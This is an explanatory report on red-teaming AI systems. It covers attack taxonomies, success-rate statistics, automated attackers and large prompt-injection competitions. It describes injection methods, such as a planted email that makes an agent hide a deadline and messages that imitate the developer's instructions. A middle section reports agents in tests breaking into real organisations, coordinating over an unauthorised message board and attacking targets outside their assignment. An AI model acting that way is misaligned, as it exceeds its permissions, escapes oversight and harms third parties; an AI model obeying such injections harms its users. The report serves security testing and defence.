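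Even when a taxonomy is complete, benchmarks may cover only part of it. Iyer and colleagues found that three widely used benchmarks together covered at most 6 of the 24 cells in their grid. The two benchmarks for agents covered the same two cells, the third covered four others, and none tested attacks that put a system out of service. Damianakis and Psounis found that the usual benchmarks for agents cover only two to four of their six classes. A developer's system could pass all of those benchmarks without being tested against, for example, an injection that invents a fictional scenario.

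### Agreement and stable boundaries

Two people using the same taxonomy should put an attack in the same family. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 80% of attacks and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

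Iyer and colleagues had two people classify 115 attacks and measured a kappa of 0.70 for the detailed categories. The annotators chose the same cell of the grid 86.1% of the time, so about one attack in seven would be counted in a different cell depending on who classified it. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), experts from the research organisation FAR.AI answered a simpler question, whether an attack had succeeded, and agreed somewhat more, with a kappa of 0.80. For taxonomies built from incidents, the closest evidence is *CTI2TTP* (2026), in which annotators looked for attack techniques in reports of ordinary cyberattacks and reached a kappa of 0.76. They sometimes disagreed about sentences that described a technique's effect without naming the technique, and such sentences are probably common in accounts of AI incidents too.

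Annotators agree less on broad categories. In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), six language models classified harmful requests, mostly by kind of cyberattack. Their overall agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa (in a version for more than two annotators) of 0.053. The paper attributes this partly to the large number of categories. Kappa was at least 0.60 for narrow categories such as keylogging and password cracking, but only 0.37 for the broader category of malware. These are hazard categories more than attack families, so the result is mainly evidence against vague labels.

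Damianakis and Psounis report much closer agreement. They had a language model label thousands of attacks, then compared its labels for a sample of 300 with those the first author had assigned without seeing the model's. On a scale where 1 means identical labels, agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Clear rules probably helped. For example, annotators first decode any hidden text, then apply the tests for each class in a fixed order. But the human annotator had helped write the definitions, so two outsiders might agree less.

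Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model, the harder task of naming the techniques in successful jailbreaks that would make the target comply in its next reply. On average it recovered 22% of the human labels at the family level, and 26% when it could consult the taxonomy. Some of the shortfall comes from having to predict the target's behaviour, but the written taxonomy alone wasn't enough for GPT-5 to reproduce the team's labels.

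Category boundaries also need to stay the same when a different team applies them or somebody rewords an attack. Suppose an attacker starts with innocent questions and makes each one slightly more harmful. Damianakis and Psounis classify this as social engineering, because each answer commits the model to the next. Giarrusso and colleagues classify it as data poisoning, because earlier messages corrupt the context. NIST defines data poisoning as tampering with training data. Three reports could therefore give three different rates for "data poisoning" even if they agreed on what happened in every attack.

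Names within a field vary as well. Iyer and colleagues found one algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), under 29 names in 376 papers. GCG searches for strings, usually meaningless to a reader, that make a model comply. Counting attacks by name would count it 29 times. Categories can also be too broad. Sixty of the detailed categories in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* each contain ten or more distinct attacks, and the largest contains 126. Such broad categories make a taxonomy appear to cover more, but testing one attack from the largest reveals little about the other 125.

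### Estimating the unseen families

Known attacks can't show how many attack families are still missing. Biologists face the same problem with species. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts that Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed a method for it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The method estimates the probability that the next draw will be a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of draws.

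Suppose a red team has sorted 200 successful attacks into families, with these invented results:

| How often the team saw the family | Families | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| More than twice | 8 | 186 |
| Twice | 4 | 8 |
| Once | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 200 |

The estimate is 6 / 200, so about 3% of further successful attacks would belong to a family the team has never seen. Over the next 100 successes, the chance of at least one such attack would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

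The method works because the two quantities have nearly the same formula. If a family has probability *p* on each draw, the chance that it is absent from *n* draws and then appears on the next is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in *n* + 1 draws is *n* + 1 times as large, because the one appearance could be on any of those draws. Summing over all families shows that the expected number seen exactly once in *n* + 1 draws, divided by *n* + 1, equals the expected probability that the next draw after *n* draws is a new family. *Forking* (2026), a paper on how language models overfit repeated text, derives this identity for independent draws from a fixed distribution.

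Attacks aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution. Attackers copy one another's successes, so a popular template can add 50 attacks to the total without adding a family, which lowers the estimate. They also change methods when a defence stops them. If the developer blocked the eight common families above, the next 200 successes would come from other families, and the 3% estimate would be useless. Damianakis and Psounis's figures suggest how large such a shift could be. Disguised text appeared in 5% of the benchmark templates, compared with the 69% among attackers who faced live defences.

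The search method matters too. *Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem* (2015) used the Good-Turing method to estimate how many stable arrangements a computer search had missed, which required assuming that a different search technique would not change the probabilities dramatically. That assumption seems doubtful for attacks on AI systems. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran two kinds of automated attack against the same safeguards and found only weak overlap in the harmful behaviours they produced, though unequal success rates explain part of the difference.

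The estimate also depends on how the red team groups attacks into families. If it merged its six rarest families into one called "other", no family would have appeared just once and the estimate would fall to zero. And the 3% estimate doesn't measure how much damage a new kind of attack could do.

No one seems to have published a use of the Good-Turing method for attack families. The nearest figure comes from Iyer and colleagues, who estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks extend their taxonomy. They caution that attacks their software failed to extract may have distorted this rate. The rate also comes from the research literature, where novelty is a reason to publish, so the share among real attackers could be much lower. A red team could still calculate the Good-Turing figure for its own results, as long as it reported the figure as an estimate for the same testers using the same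 methods on an unchanged system.

### Resistance to held-out families

Gaps in a taxonomy would matter less if a defence that stops known attack families also stopped unknown ones. Researchers can test this by withholding one family while developing a defence, then attacking the defence with that family.

Some defences work well against kinds of attack that were not used to train them. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected parts of a language model. After training on only plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, it rejected 96.44% of attacks. Training on three families, including handwritten jailbreaks and GCG strings, gave 96.58%. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector of attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. It caught 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training data,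 with no false alarms.

The second result is less general than it looks because its four families, which are four published ways of generating attacks, all have the same goal. The detector may have learned to recognise requests for hidden instructions, however the attacker phrases them. The *AttentionSwitch* result covers more varied attacks, but the underlying language model's safety training may already have included similar ones, so a family kept out of the last stage of development isn't necessarily new to the whole system.

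In other tests, results carried over less well from one attack method to another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* compared a genetic search, which repeatedly mutates and selects prompts, with attacks written by a language model. The genetic search got past a safeguard called the guard 3% of the time, while the model-written attacks did so 19% of the time, despite a median of only 24 tries per target behaviour against the search's 720. The ranking of the safeguards also changed. A prompt that primes the model to refuse failed 75% of the time under the genetic search, far more often than the guard, but only 7% of the time under the model-written attacks, less often than the guard. A developer who had tested with the genetic search alone would have kept the guard and might have dropped the prompt.

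How well a defence generalises also depends on the attacks used to train it. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) found that its defence generalised well to unseen jailbreaks when trained on material from two attack methods, but less well when trained on material from two others. Resistance to known attack families therefore sometimes predicts resistance to new ones, but a developer can't assume this without testing the system on held-out attacks.

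The result depends on which data researchers hold out. The cross-benchmark clusters suggest that a classifier could learn a dataset's style and appear to recognise a new attack family from the same source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) therefore proposes holding out whole datasets, so that the classifier is also tested on unfamiliar wording. For a release decision, a stricter version would have outsiders supply the held-out family after the developer had finalised the defence.

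### Who revises a taxonomy, and what changes

New attacks usually prompt revisions, but taxonomies differ in their rules for accepting them. Damianakis and Psounis set four conditions for a new class. It must work in a way that no existing class covers, not be expressible as a technique within one, recur in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and have a distinct kind of defence that targets it. They would merge two classes if models turned out to handle both in a single decision, or if one class could absorb all the other's techniques. These conditions make it hard to add classes, which helps keep results comparable, but new techniques can still be added within existing classes.

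ATLAS changes faster. Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies, and by May 2026 MITRE had moved to monthly releases. In autumn 2025 MITRE added techniques for AI agents, developed with the security company Zenity. According to Vectra AI, the catalogue grew to 84 techniques that November. A red team that had tested 60 of the 66 techniques in the September version could have claimed 91% coverage. Two months later, the same tests would have covered 71%, assuming that MITRE had kept all the old techniques.

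OWASP publishes its list of risks for language-model applications in editions and combines expert votes with incident data. The two can conflict. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* reports that misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh in 2026 because of incident data, although the experts had ranked it lower.

Revising an entry can disrupt comparisons between years. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* traces the history of one such entry. The first list, in 2023, had no separate entry for leaks of an application's hidden instructions. The 2025 edition added one, called system prompt leakage. The 2026 edition renamed it hidden context exposure and widened it to cover any background material that an attacker can read back but the user isn't meant to see. Suppose the shop's red team found four leaks of the refund rules in 2025. In 2026 it finds the same four,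 plus five leaks of staff notes that the agent loads in the background. The entry's count rises from four to nine, even if the notes were just as exposed in 2025.

OWASP's numbering adds to the confusion because entries are numbered by rank, so a risk's number can change between editions. In 2025, number five was improper output handling, which CyberSaint says has since fallen to tenth. SC Media lists data and model poisoning as number five in 2026. A chart of "number five" findings over time would therefore combine two unrelated risks.

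When a taxonomy splits a category, a red team can't divide its old total between the new categories without going back to the individual findings. In April 2026, for example, MITRE split ATT&CK's defense evasion tactic into stealth and defense impairment. MITRE also reversed an earlier change in October 2026, when it restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that it had retired many versions before. A red team can prepare for such changes by recording the taxonomy version it used and keeping the full attack transcripts, so that it can reclassify a sample under the new version.

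### Harmful acts without an outside attacker

Taxonomy revisions so far have mostly covered new ways for people to attack AI systems. Several events in 2026 raised a harder problem because AI agents carried out the attacks without any outsider tricking them into it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive appeared to be learning how the test's scoring program worked. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured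 tests, as the news agency Anadolu reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

AISI then observed similar behaviour in a simulation, where no real organisation was at risk. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they depend on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was 6.3%. OpenAI's filters for hacking-related activity were switched off for Astra's test, so 29.2% is not an estimate for the released product.

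Most attack taxonomies don't cover these events well. NIST's taxonomy excludes failures that need no adversary. Damianakis and Psounis, Giarrusso and colleagues, and Iyer and colleagues classify what an attacker does to a model, but nobody attacked the model in these events. ATT&CK could describe the steps of the break-in at Hugging Face, with the agents as the intruders. That would help Hugging Face repair its defences, but it wouldn't explain why agents in a test had attacked a real company.

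Some schemes did have categories that fit these incidents. OWASP's list for agentic applications, which according to CyberSaint appeared in December 2025, before the incidents, includes rogue agents. The default risk categories that Zhang and colleagues use for automated red-teaming include goal drift, permission creep and loss of human oversight. These categories describe what went wrong with the agent and don't require an attacker. They are also broad. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, had arguably drifted from their goal, exceeded their permissions and escaped oversight. The results on agreement suggest that two teams might well classify the same incident differently.

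Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the omission elsewhere to red-teaming's origins in war games and computer security, where a threat usually meant a hostile person. Microsoft's five-field record is more flexible because its actor can be someone who means no harm. But the actor field names the person the red team is imitating, and AISI's simulation had no such person. A red team could leave that field empty and fill in the other four, listing the agent as the system and the missing restrictions as the weakness.

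It would also need a statistic other than the attack success rate, because AISI's runs contained no attack on the model. The 29.2% is a harm rate, the probability that one trial of a stated kind produces a harmful result, and each trial here was an ordinary assignment. *N* in the formula for expected harm would therefore have to include every task customers give the agent, not only attempts by people who want it to fail.

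## How a system is tested against families of attacks

Suppose the shop that received the kettle email has repaired its support agent and wants to know whether the agent can go back into service. The shop's red team has a taxonomy of attacks, two weeks, and a copy of the agent connected to a simulated payment system.

### A campaign from start to finish

The team chooses attack families that fit its threat model, a fraudster who can write to the inbox and the chat window. It includes indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks, but adds training data poisoning only if the shop retrains the agent on customers' messages.

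Next, the team sets the testers' access and budget. Testers may see more than a real attacker would, such as the agent's hidden instructions or which filter stopped them, to make up for having less time. The budget can change the result a great deal. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong injection succeeded against an Anthropic model 4.7% of the time on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. An attacker with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and one with a hundred attempts 63%.

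The team should write its success criteria before anyone attacks, because afterwards it may be tempted to excuse near misses. For the shop, success could mean that the agent calls the refund tool for an order that isn't the sender's, which a program can check. Written answers are harder to score. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of Beam, a language model whose weights the company has published. For requests about biological weapons, Gray Swan scored each answer out of 18 points, using five or six criteria, and counted 13 or more as a success. This rule keeps vague answers from counting as jailbreaks, but it also excludes a 12-point answer that might still help someone.

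Testers then attack the system, watch how it responds and revise the attack. A program or a model usually judges the results first, and people check some of them. At Reflection AI, safety staff read the violations that the company's automated attackers produced.

A model can respond differently to the same input, so the team should rerun each successful attack from a fresh start. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks on the same models those attacks had originally broken. At least half worked again on Claude and GPT models, but some did not. The team should record how often each attack works and keep even those that work half the time, since a thief who can send ten emails would almost certainly succeed with at least one.

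The developer then fixes the system and tests it again. To protect Beam from injections, Reflection AI added a short policy to its agent software, telling the model to treat whatever its tools return as data and never as instructions. The company then repeated two sets of attacks. The success rate fell from 3.1% to 0.3% on one set and from 3.6% to zero on the other. The company also checked that Beam could still do its job. Without any attack, Beam completed 86.6% of the first set's tasks, down from 87.6%, and 85% of the second set's, up from 83.3%, a difference of one task. This check matters because an agent can resist attacks simply by doing very little. Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the models in the comparison, had a low attack success rate partly because it completed few tasks even without an attack.

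This retest used the same wording as the test before the repair, so, as Reflection AI acknowledges, it doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. A stricter retest would give the repaired system to testers who know about the repair and can look for a way round it. The policy is also part of Reflection AI's own software, so it doesn't come with the downloaded weights.

The cycle usually repeats. Reflection AI tested versions of Beam throughout development and used failures from earlier rounds in training. Training on these failures is sensible as long as the red team holds some attacks back for later tests.

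### Many families or a few

A team with 1,000 attempts could make 50 in each of 20 attack families or 200 in each of five. If every family contains an attack that works on 1% of attempts, and attempts are independent, 50 attempts have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, chance of revealing a given family's weakness, and 200 attempts have an 87% chance. On average, testing 20 families would expose about eight weak ones, while testing five would expose about four. But finding nothing in 50 attempts is poor evidence that a family is harmless.

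Real attempts aren't independent, because testers learn from their failures. The fiftieth attempt in a family is usually better informed than the first, which favours depth. Depth also makes sense for the attacks that would do the most damage if they succeeded, which for the shop are those that move money.

Reflection AI tested for both breadth and depth. Its internal testers made more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours, guided by a taxonomy of 19 attack families. If they spread these attempts evenly across the families and seven groups of harms, each family received about 105 attempts, and each combination of family and harm about 15. Fifteen attempts give only a 14% chance of revealing a weakness that appears in 1% of attempts. For depth, the company hired Gray Swan to run an automated attacker called Shade, which made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Each scenario specified a harmful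 goal, and Shade chose the technique.

Attacks that work on one product can also be tried on others, which saves some of the budget. The cloud company Lambda and the University of California, Berkeley, ran a prompt-injection competition and grouped its 1,433 winning attacks. According to Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, many of the attacks were not specific to one kind of application. Essentially the same trick got a fake approval past an expenses agent and made a supply agent order 50 times too much stock. A company that tests each of its agents with a separate list of scenarios could miss that the same trick works on several of them.

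### How CART chooses its next test

CART, Microsoft Research's automated red-teaming system, begins broadly and goes deeper where it finds failures. It uses one model, the Challenger, to write tests for the target and another, the Judge, to score the results. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a run first covers each of 12 risk categories once. After that, one round in four normally starts from a stored case, taken from sources such as public benchmarks. In the other rounds, CART chooses a category by Thompson sampling, a method for dividing effort between options whose value is uncertain. For each category with *n* tests and *f* failures so far, it draws a random number

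θ ~ Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1)

and tests the category with the highest draw. The Beta distribution here represents what the results so far suggest about the category's failure rate. After ten tests with six failures, the draw averages 0.58, so CART returns to that category often. After ten tests without a failure it averages 0.08. After just one harmless test it averages 0.33 and varies widely, so a category that CART has barely tested still has a fair chance of selection.

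The Challenger then writes a test using the category, a strategy and a summary of earlier results. It must vary something, such as the language, the format or the user's role, because otherwise it would keep rewording its first successful test. In one 99-round run, the first failure came in round 13, just after the 12-test opening pass. Of the 87 tests after that pass, 58 went to the two weakest categories.

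Zhang and colleagues compared CART with static replay, which sends the stored cases unchanged. They used 4,090 cases and seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CART found a higher failure rate than replay on every model with a replay result. The difference was largest for agents, where replay found almost no failures.

The comparison doesn't show how much of CART's overall advantage over replay came from better attacks. In the runs based on collections of harmful requests, failure rates were high for hallucination and excessive refusal, which need no attacker, and among the lowest for jailbreaks. Both methods scored all seven models on three abilities, such as following the right instructions, and CART found a lower average risk than replay in eight of these 21 comparisons. Some of CART's advantage therefore probably comes from testing things that the stored prompts left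 out, which is useful to a red team but isn't evidence of stronger attacks.

The choice of Challenger greatly affected the measured failure rate. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the target fixed as Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and tried all 49 pairings of seven Challengers with seven Judges. Kimi's failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%. It averaged 58% when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and 13% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The Challenger accounted for 74% of the variation and the Judge for 6%, although each pairing was run only once. A failure rate from such a system is hard to interpret without knowing which model did the attacking. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the rate doesn't estimate how often Kimi fails in ordinary use, because CART deliberately runs most of its tests where failures are expected.

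### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

Expert testers are good at attacks that require understanding the product or holding a long conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested defences against which automated single-message attacks had reported success rates below 10%. People who could send several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time. The attacker and the number of messages both changed, so the comparison doesn't show that human skill caused the difference. Automated attackers can now hold conversations too, and Shade can spread its 200 attempts over several conversations.

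Experts are also slow and expensive. Reflection AI bought 1,500 hours of outside testing, or about 115 hours for each of its 13 harm categories. A small team may also reuse techniques that worked before and so miss a family of attacks.

Public competitions bring in more people and ideas, but contestants work for prizes and within scenarios the organisers wrote. Turnout can also be low. Bozdemir and Bertollo, in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, describe a ten-day contest with 504 registrations and 217 active players. Simple jailbreaks worked well on some of its 11 challenges, while layered defences held up on others.

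A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid weakness they report. The product is usually already in use, so a bounty can reveal faults in the connections between the model, its tools and its users' accounts that a test copy may lack. But bounty hunters generally report only their successes, so the developer cannot calculate a success rate. A month without reports could mean that the system is secure or that the reward is too small. Bounties and competitions can overlap. Beam, for instance, is a target in a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agent software that is already in use.

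Automated attackers can run many attacks and repeat a test after every change. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present an agent that assembles attacks from a plain description of the goal. They say it reduces weeks of work to hours, and they report a success rate of about 85% against Llama Scout, a 2025 model from Meta, without anyone writing code. They work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the agent, and Llama Scout is no longer a demanding target. The time saving is plausible, but the agent mostly combines attacks and disguises from an existing library, so it could miss a new family of attacks.

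An automated attacker may also work better against some targets than others. Gray Swan trained Shade's injection attacks against Claude models, so Reflection AI advises caution when comparing Beam's result with those of other models.

### The Agent Red Teaming competition

The largest set of results by attack type comes from the 2025 competition whose successful attacks Gray Swan and AISI later clustered by similarity. From 8 March to 6 April, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, competing for $171,800 in prizes. In each scenario, an agent had simulated tools and a policy, and attackers tried to make it commit a specific violation, such as disclosing another patient's medical record. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges first decided whether an attack had succeeded, and contestants could appeal to AISI's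 experts.

About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of violation it faced. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives these average success rates, in per cent:

| Violation | Direct attacks | Indirect injections | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 | 17.1 |
| Adopting a conflicting objective | 7.0 | – | 7.0 |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
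| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 | 15.9 |
| All | 5.7 | 27.1 | 12.7 |

The paper defines the rate per user session. Only about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded, which is within the range of 1.47% to 6.49% across models in Gray Swan's summary.

The difference between the two attack types is largest for prohibited actions, where indirect injections succeeded almost nine times as often. This suggests that the shop should spend more of its budget on the inbox than on the chat window. But contestants chose their own attacks and may have used injections mainly where they looked promising, so the table doesn't show what would happen if equally skilled people tried both types in the same scenarios. A model's entry date could also matter, since OpenAI's o3 joined late and, according to the paper, this may have inflated its rate.

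The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With a single query, the attacks succeeded on between 20% and 60% of the behaviours tested, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 queries, most agents had violated nearly every policy. These attacks were all already proven, so the result applies to an attacker who has a good collection of them and less to a beginner who has to invent one. One of the most common families used messages that imitated the developer's instructions to the model, and variants of it had worked on every model and every behaviour.

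### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, covered one attack family and set a harder goal. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. In one scenario, a planted email tells an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a model scored the reply from 0 to 10. The organisers chose the pass mark of 7 from experience.

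The competition had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Participants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues count 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, because people rarely submit attacks that have visibly failed. The paper calculates success rates per attempt, so a working attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

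By that measure, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and against Claude in 13. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues also labelled each attempt with the strategies it used, an average of four out of 27. The most successful strategy, imitating the model's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time, only slightly above the overall rate of 3.2%. Attempts against the most vulnerable model succeeded at 17 times the rate of those against the most robust. The choice of model therefore seems to have mattered much more than the choice of strategy, although overlapping labels would hide some of the differences between strategies. Success rates also varied by kind of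 agent, from 4.8% for agents that call tools to 3.1% for those that operate a computer's screen and 2.5% for coding agents. Only one strategy was among the top three for more than one kind of agent, so a family of attacks that does badly against a coding agent may still be worth trying on the shop's agent.

One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. A single participant contributed all 63 successful attacks based on it. This is a good argument for inviting many people, since a smaller team might not have included that person.

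Testing attacks on a weaker stand-in is unlikely to be enough. When the organisers replayed attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, 44% to 81% of them worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

Attackers in the competition saw the whole conversation before writing the injection, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could see which tools the agent had used. A stranger emailing the shop would have to guess most of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable given how much the attackers knew, but a more skilful attacker with the same information could succeed more often, and the competition did not allow follow-up messages. The organisers had also switched off extended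 reasoning in most of the models.

Reflection AI lists further rounds of the Arena in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Newer figures come from a benchmark Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. According to TechFeed, it has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results for an attacker with 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Against two other versions of GPT-5.6, the attacker succeeded 30.4% and 43.9% of the time.

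Anthropic's lead is large, but the company helped to build the benchmark. The Arena's organisers had also given each participating developer the attacks made on its own models, so that it could improve those models. Some of the lead may therefore reflect familiarity with this style of attack. Rankings also change from test to test. Claude Sonnet 5, at 5.9%, did worse than Opus 5 on this benchmark. But in a different injection test, which Anthropic ran without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5.

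### Why fixed attack sets age

Developers often test a new defence by replaying published jailbreaks or injections. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) object that these attacks worked on earlier models and were not designed against the new defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to 12 well-known defences, using both human attackers and automated methods, and fully or substantially broke all 12. Dziemian and colleagues, citing this work, note that some defences with no previously reported successful attacks were easy to bypass. The defences used a variety of mechanisms, so the result is hard to attribute to one poor design.

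Beam's results show a similar contrast in a more recent model. The fixed injection succeeded 3.1% of the time even without the protective policy, and several other models resisted it every time. When Shade could revise its attacks, individual attempts still rarely succeeded, but at least one eventually did in most scenarios for prompt injection and three other kinds of attack. The two tests used different tasks, so adaptation alone doesn't explain the difference.

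Fixed sets also go out of date because developers learn from them. Once an attack is public, a developer can train a model to refuse it or write a filter for it, which improves the model's score even if the model is no better at resisting other attacks. TechFeed reports that the new injection benchmark replaced the one built from the 2025 competition because almost none of the old benchmark's attacks still worked on Claude models. A low success rate on an old set may mean that the model is robust or that the set is out of date, and testers can tell which only by trying new attacks.

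CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt their techniques to each target. The Arena's organisers plan new scenarios for every round. They keep most of the successful attacks private and have published only 95, none of which worked on any closed model. This secrecy keeps the test from going out of date as quickly, but outsiders have to trust the organisers' account of what the attack set contains.

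An old set of attacks is still useful for checking that a known weakness hasn't returned. The shop should send its agent the kettle email after every update, since a new model or a rewritten instruction could undo the fix. The shop also needs testers who write new emails each time, although their results will be harder to compare between updates because both the agent and the attacks change.

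## What an attack success rate measures

The 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition yielded two attack success rates (ASRs) for the same attacks, 12.7% per user session and 3.4% per attempt. Both are correct, but comparing the competition with another test requires knowing which of the two rates that test reported. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often compare ASRs that don't measure the same thing, or don't measure it accurately, and draw conclusions about safety that the numbers can't support.

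### The quantity behind the rate

An ASR is an estimate, as an opinion poll is an estimate of what a whole electorate thinks. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, it estimates a probability that depends on three things:

- the success criteria, which determine which responses count as successes
- the distribution of goals, meaning what attackers want and how often they want it
- the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's access, information and resources

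Changing any of these changes the probability, even if the system stays the same. The shop's support agent, for example, would have a different success rate against strangers who send a single email about a refund than against customers who argue with it for hours.

Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if two conditions hold. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call *conceptual coherence*, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. In their medical analogy, nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each ASR accurately measures its own probability. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise but can't make up for failing either condition.

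The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because many ASRs give the share of attack goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Suppose testers make 50 attempts at each of 100 goals, and 40 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, each on a different goal. The ASR is 40% per goal and 0.8% per attempt. Papers also differ in whether an attack must use the same wording for every goal, and in whether the attackers developed it on the same goals used to score it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" meant different things in different papers.

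### One attempt or many

One of their examples compares two attacks on Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests, while GCG, which searches for strings that make a model comply, succeeded on 31%. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model samples words. They then used a scoring model to select the most promising response for the judge. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps but collected only one response at the end.

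If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. So

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If the model refuses a request 99 times in 100 (*p* = 0.01), 392 attempts give about a 98% chance of at least one success. The request would therefore almost always count as a success under the first method and almost never under the second. GCG may still be the weaker attack, but this comparison can't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tried 392 of the strings that GCG produced during optimization.

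Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well an attacker could do without a jailbreak. An earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request but had sent the plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B, 31% of the plain requests succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each, at a setting that made the model's wording very random, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original evaluation had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Llama 2 is also long obsolete, so the 83% can't be used to estimate how often a current model would comply. But a new jailbreak scored on its best of 50 attempts should have to beat 50 attempts at the plain request.

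The formula also shows why a single-attempt rate doesn't determine what a persistent attacker can achieve. Suppose two systems are each tested on 100 goals. In the first, attempts at every goal succeed 1% of the time. In the second, attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 99 never do. Both systems have a single-attempt rate of 1%. After 100 attempts per goal, the expected share of goals achieved at least once is 63% for the first system and still 1% for the second.

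Real systems fall in between. The Decoder's figures for an Anthropic model, reported earlier, were 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The shortfall suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others, although similarity between attempts could also explain it.

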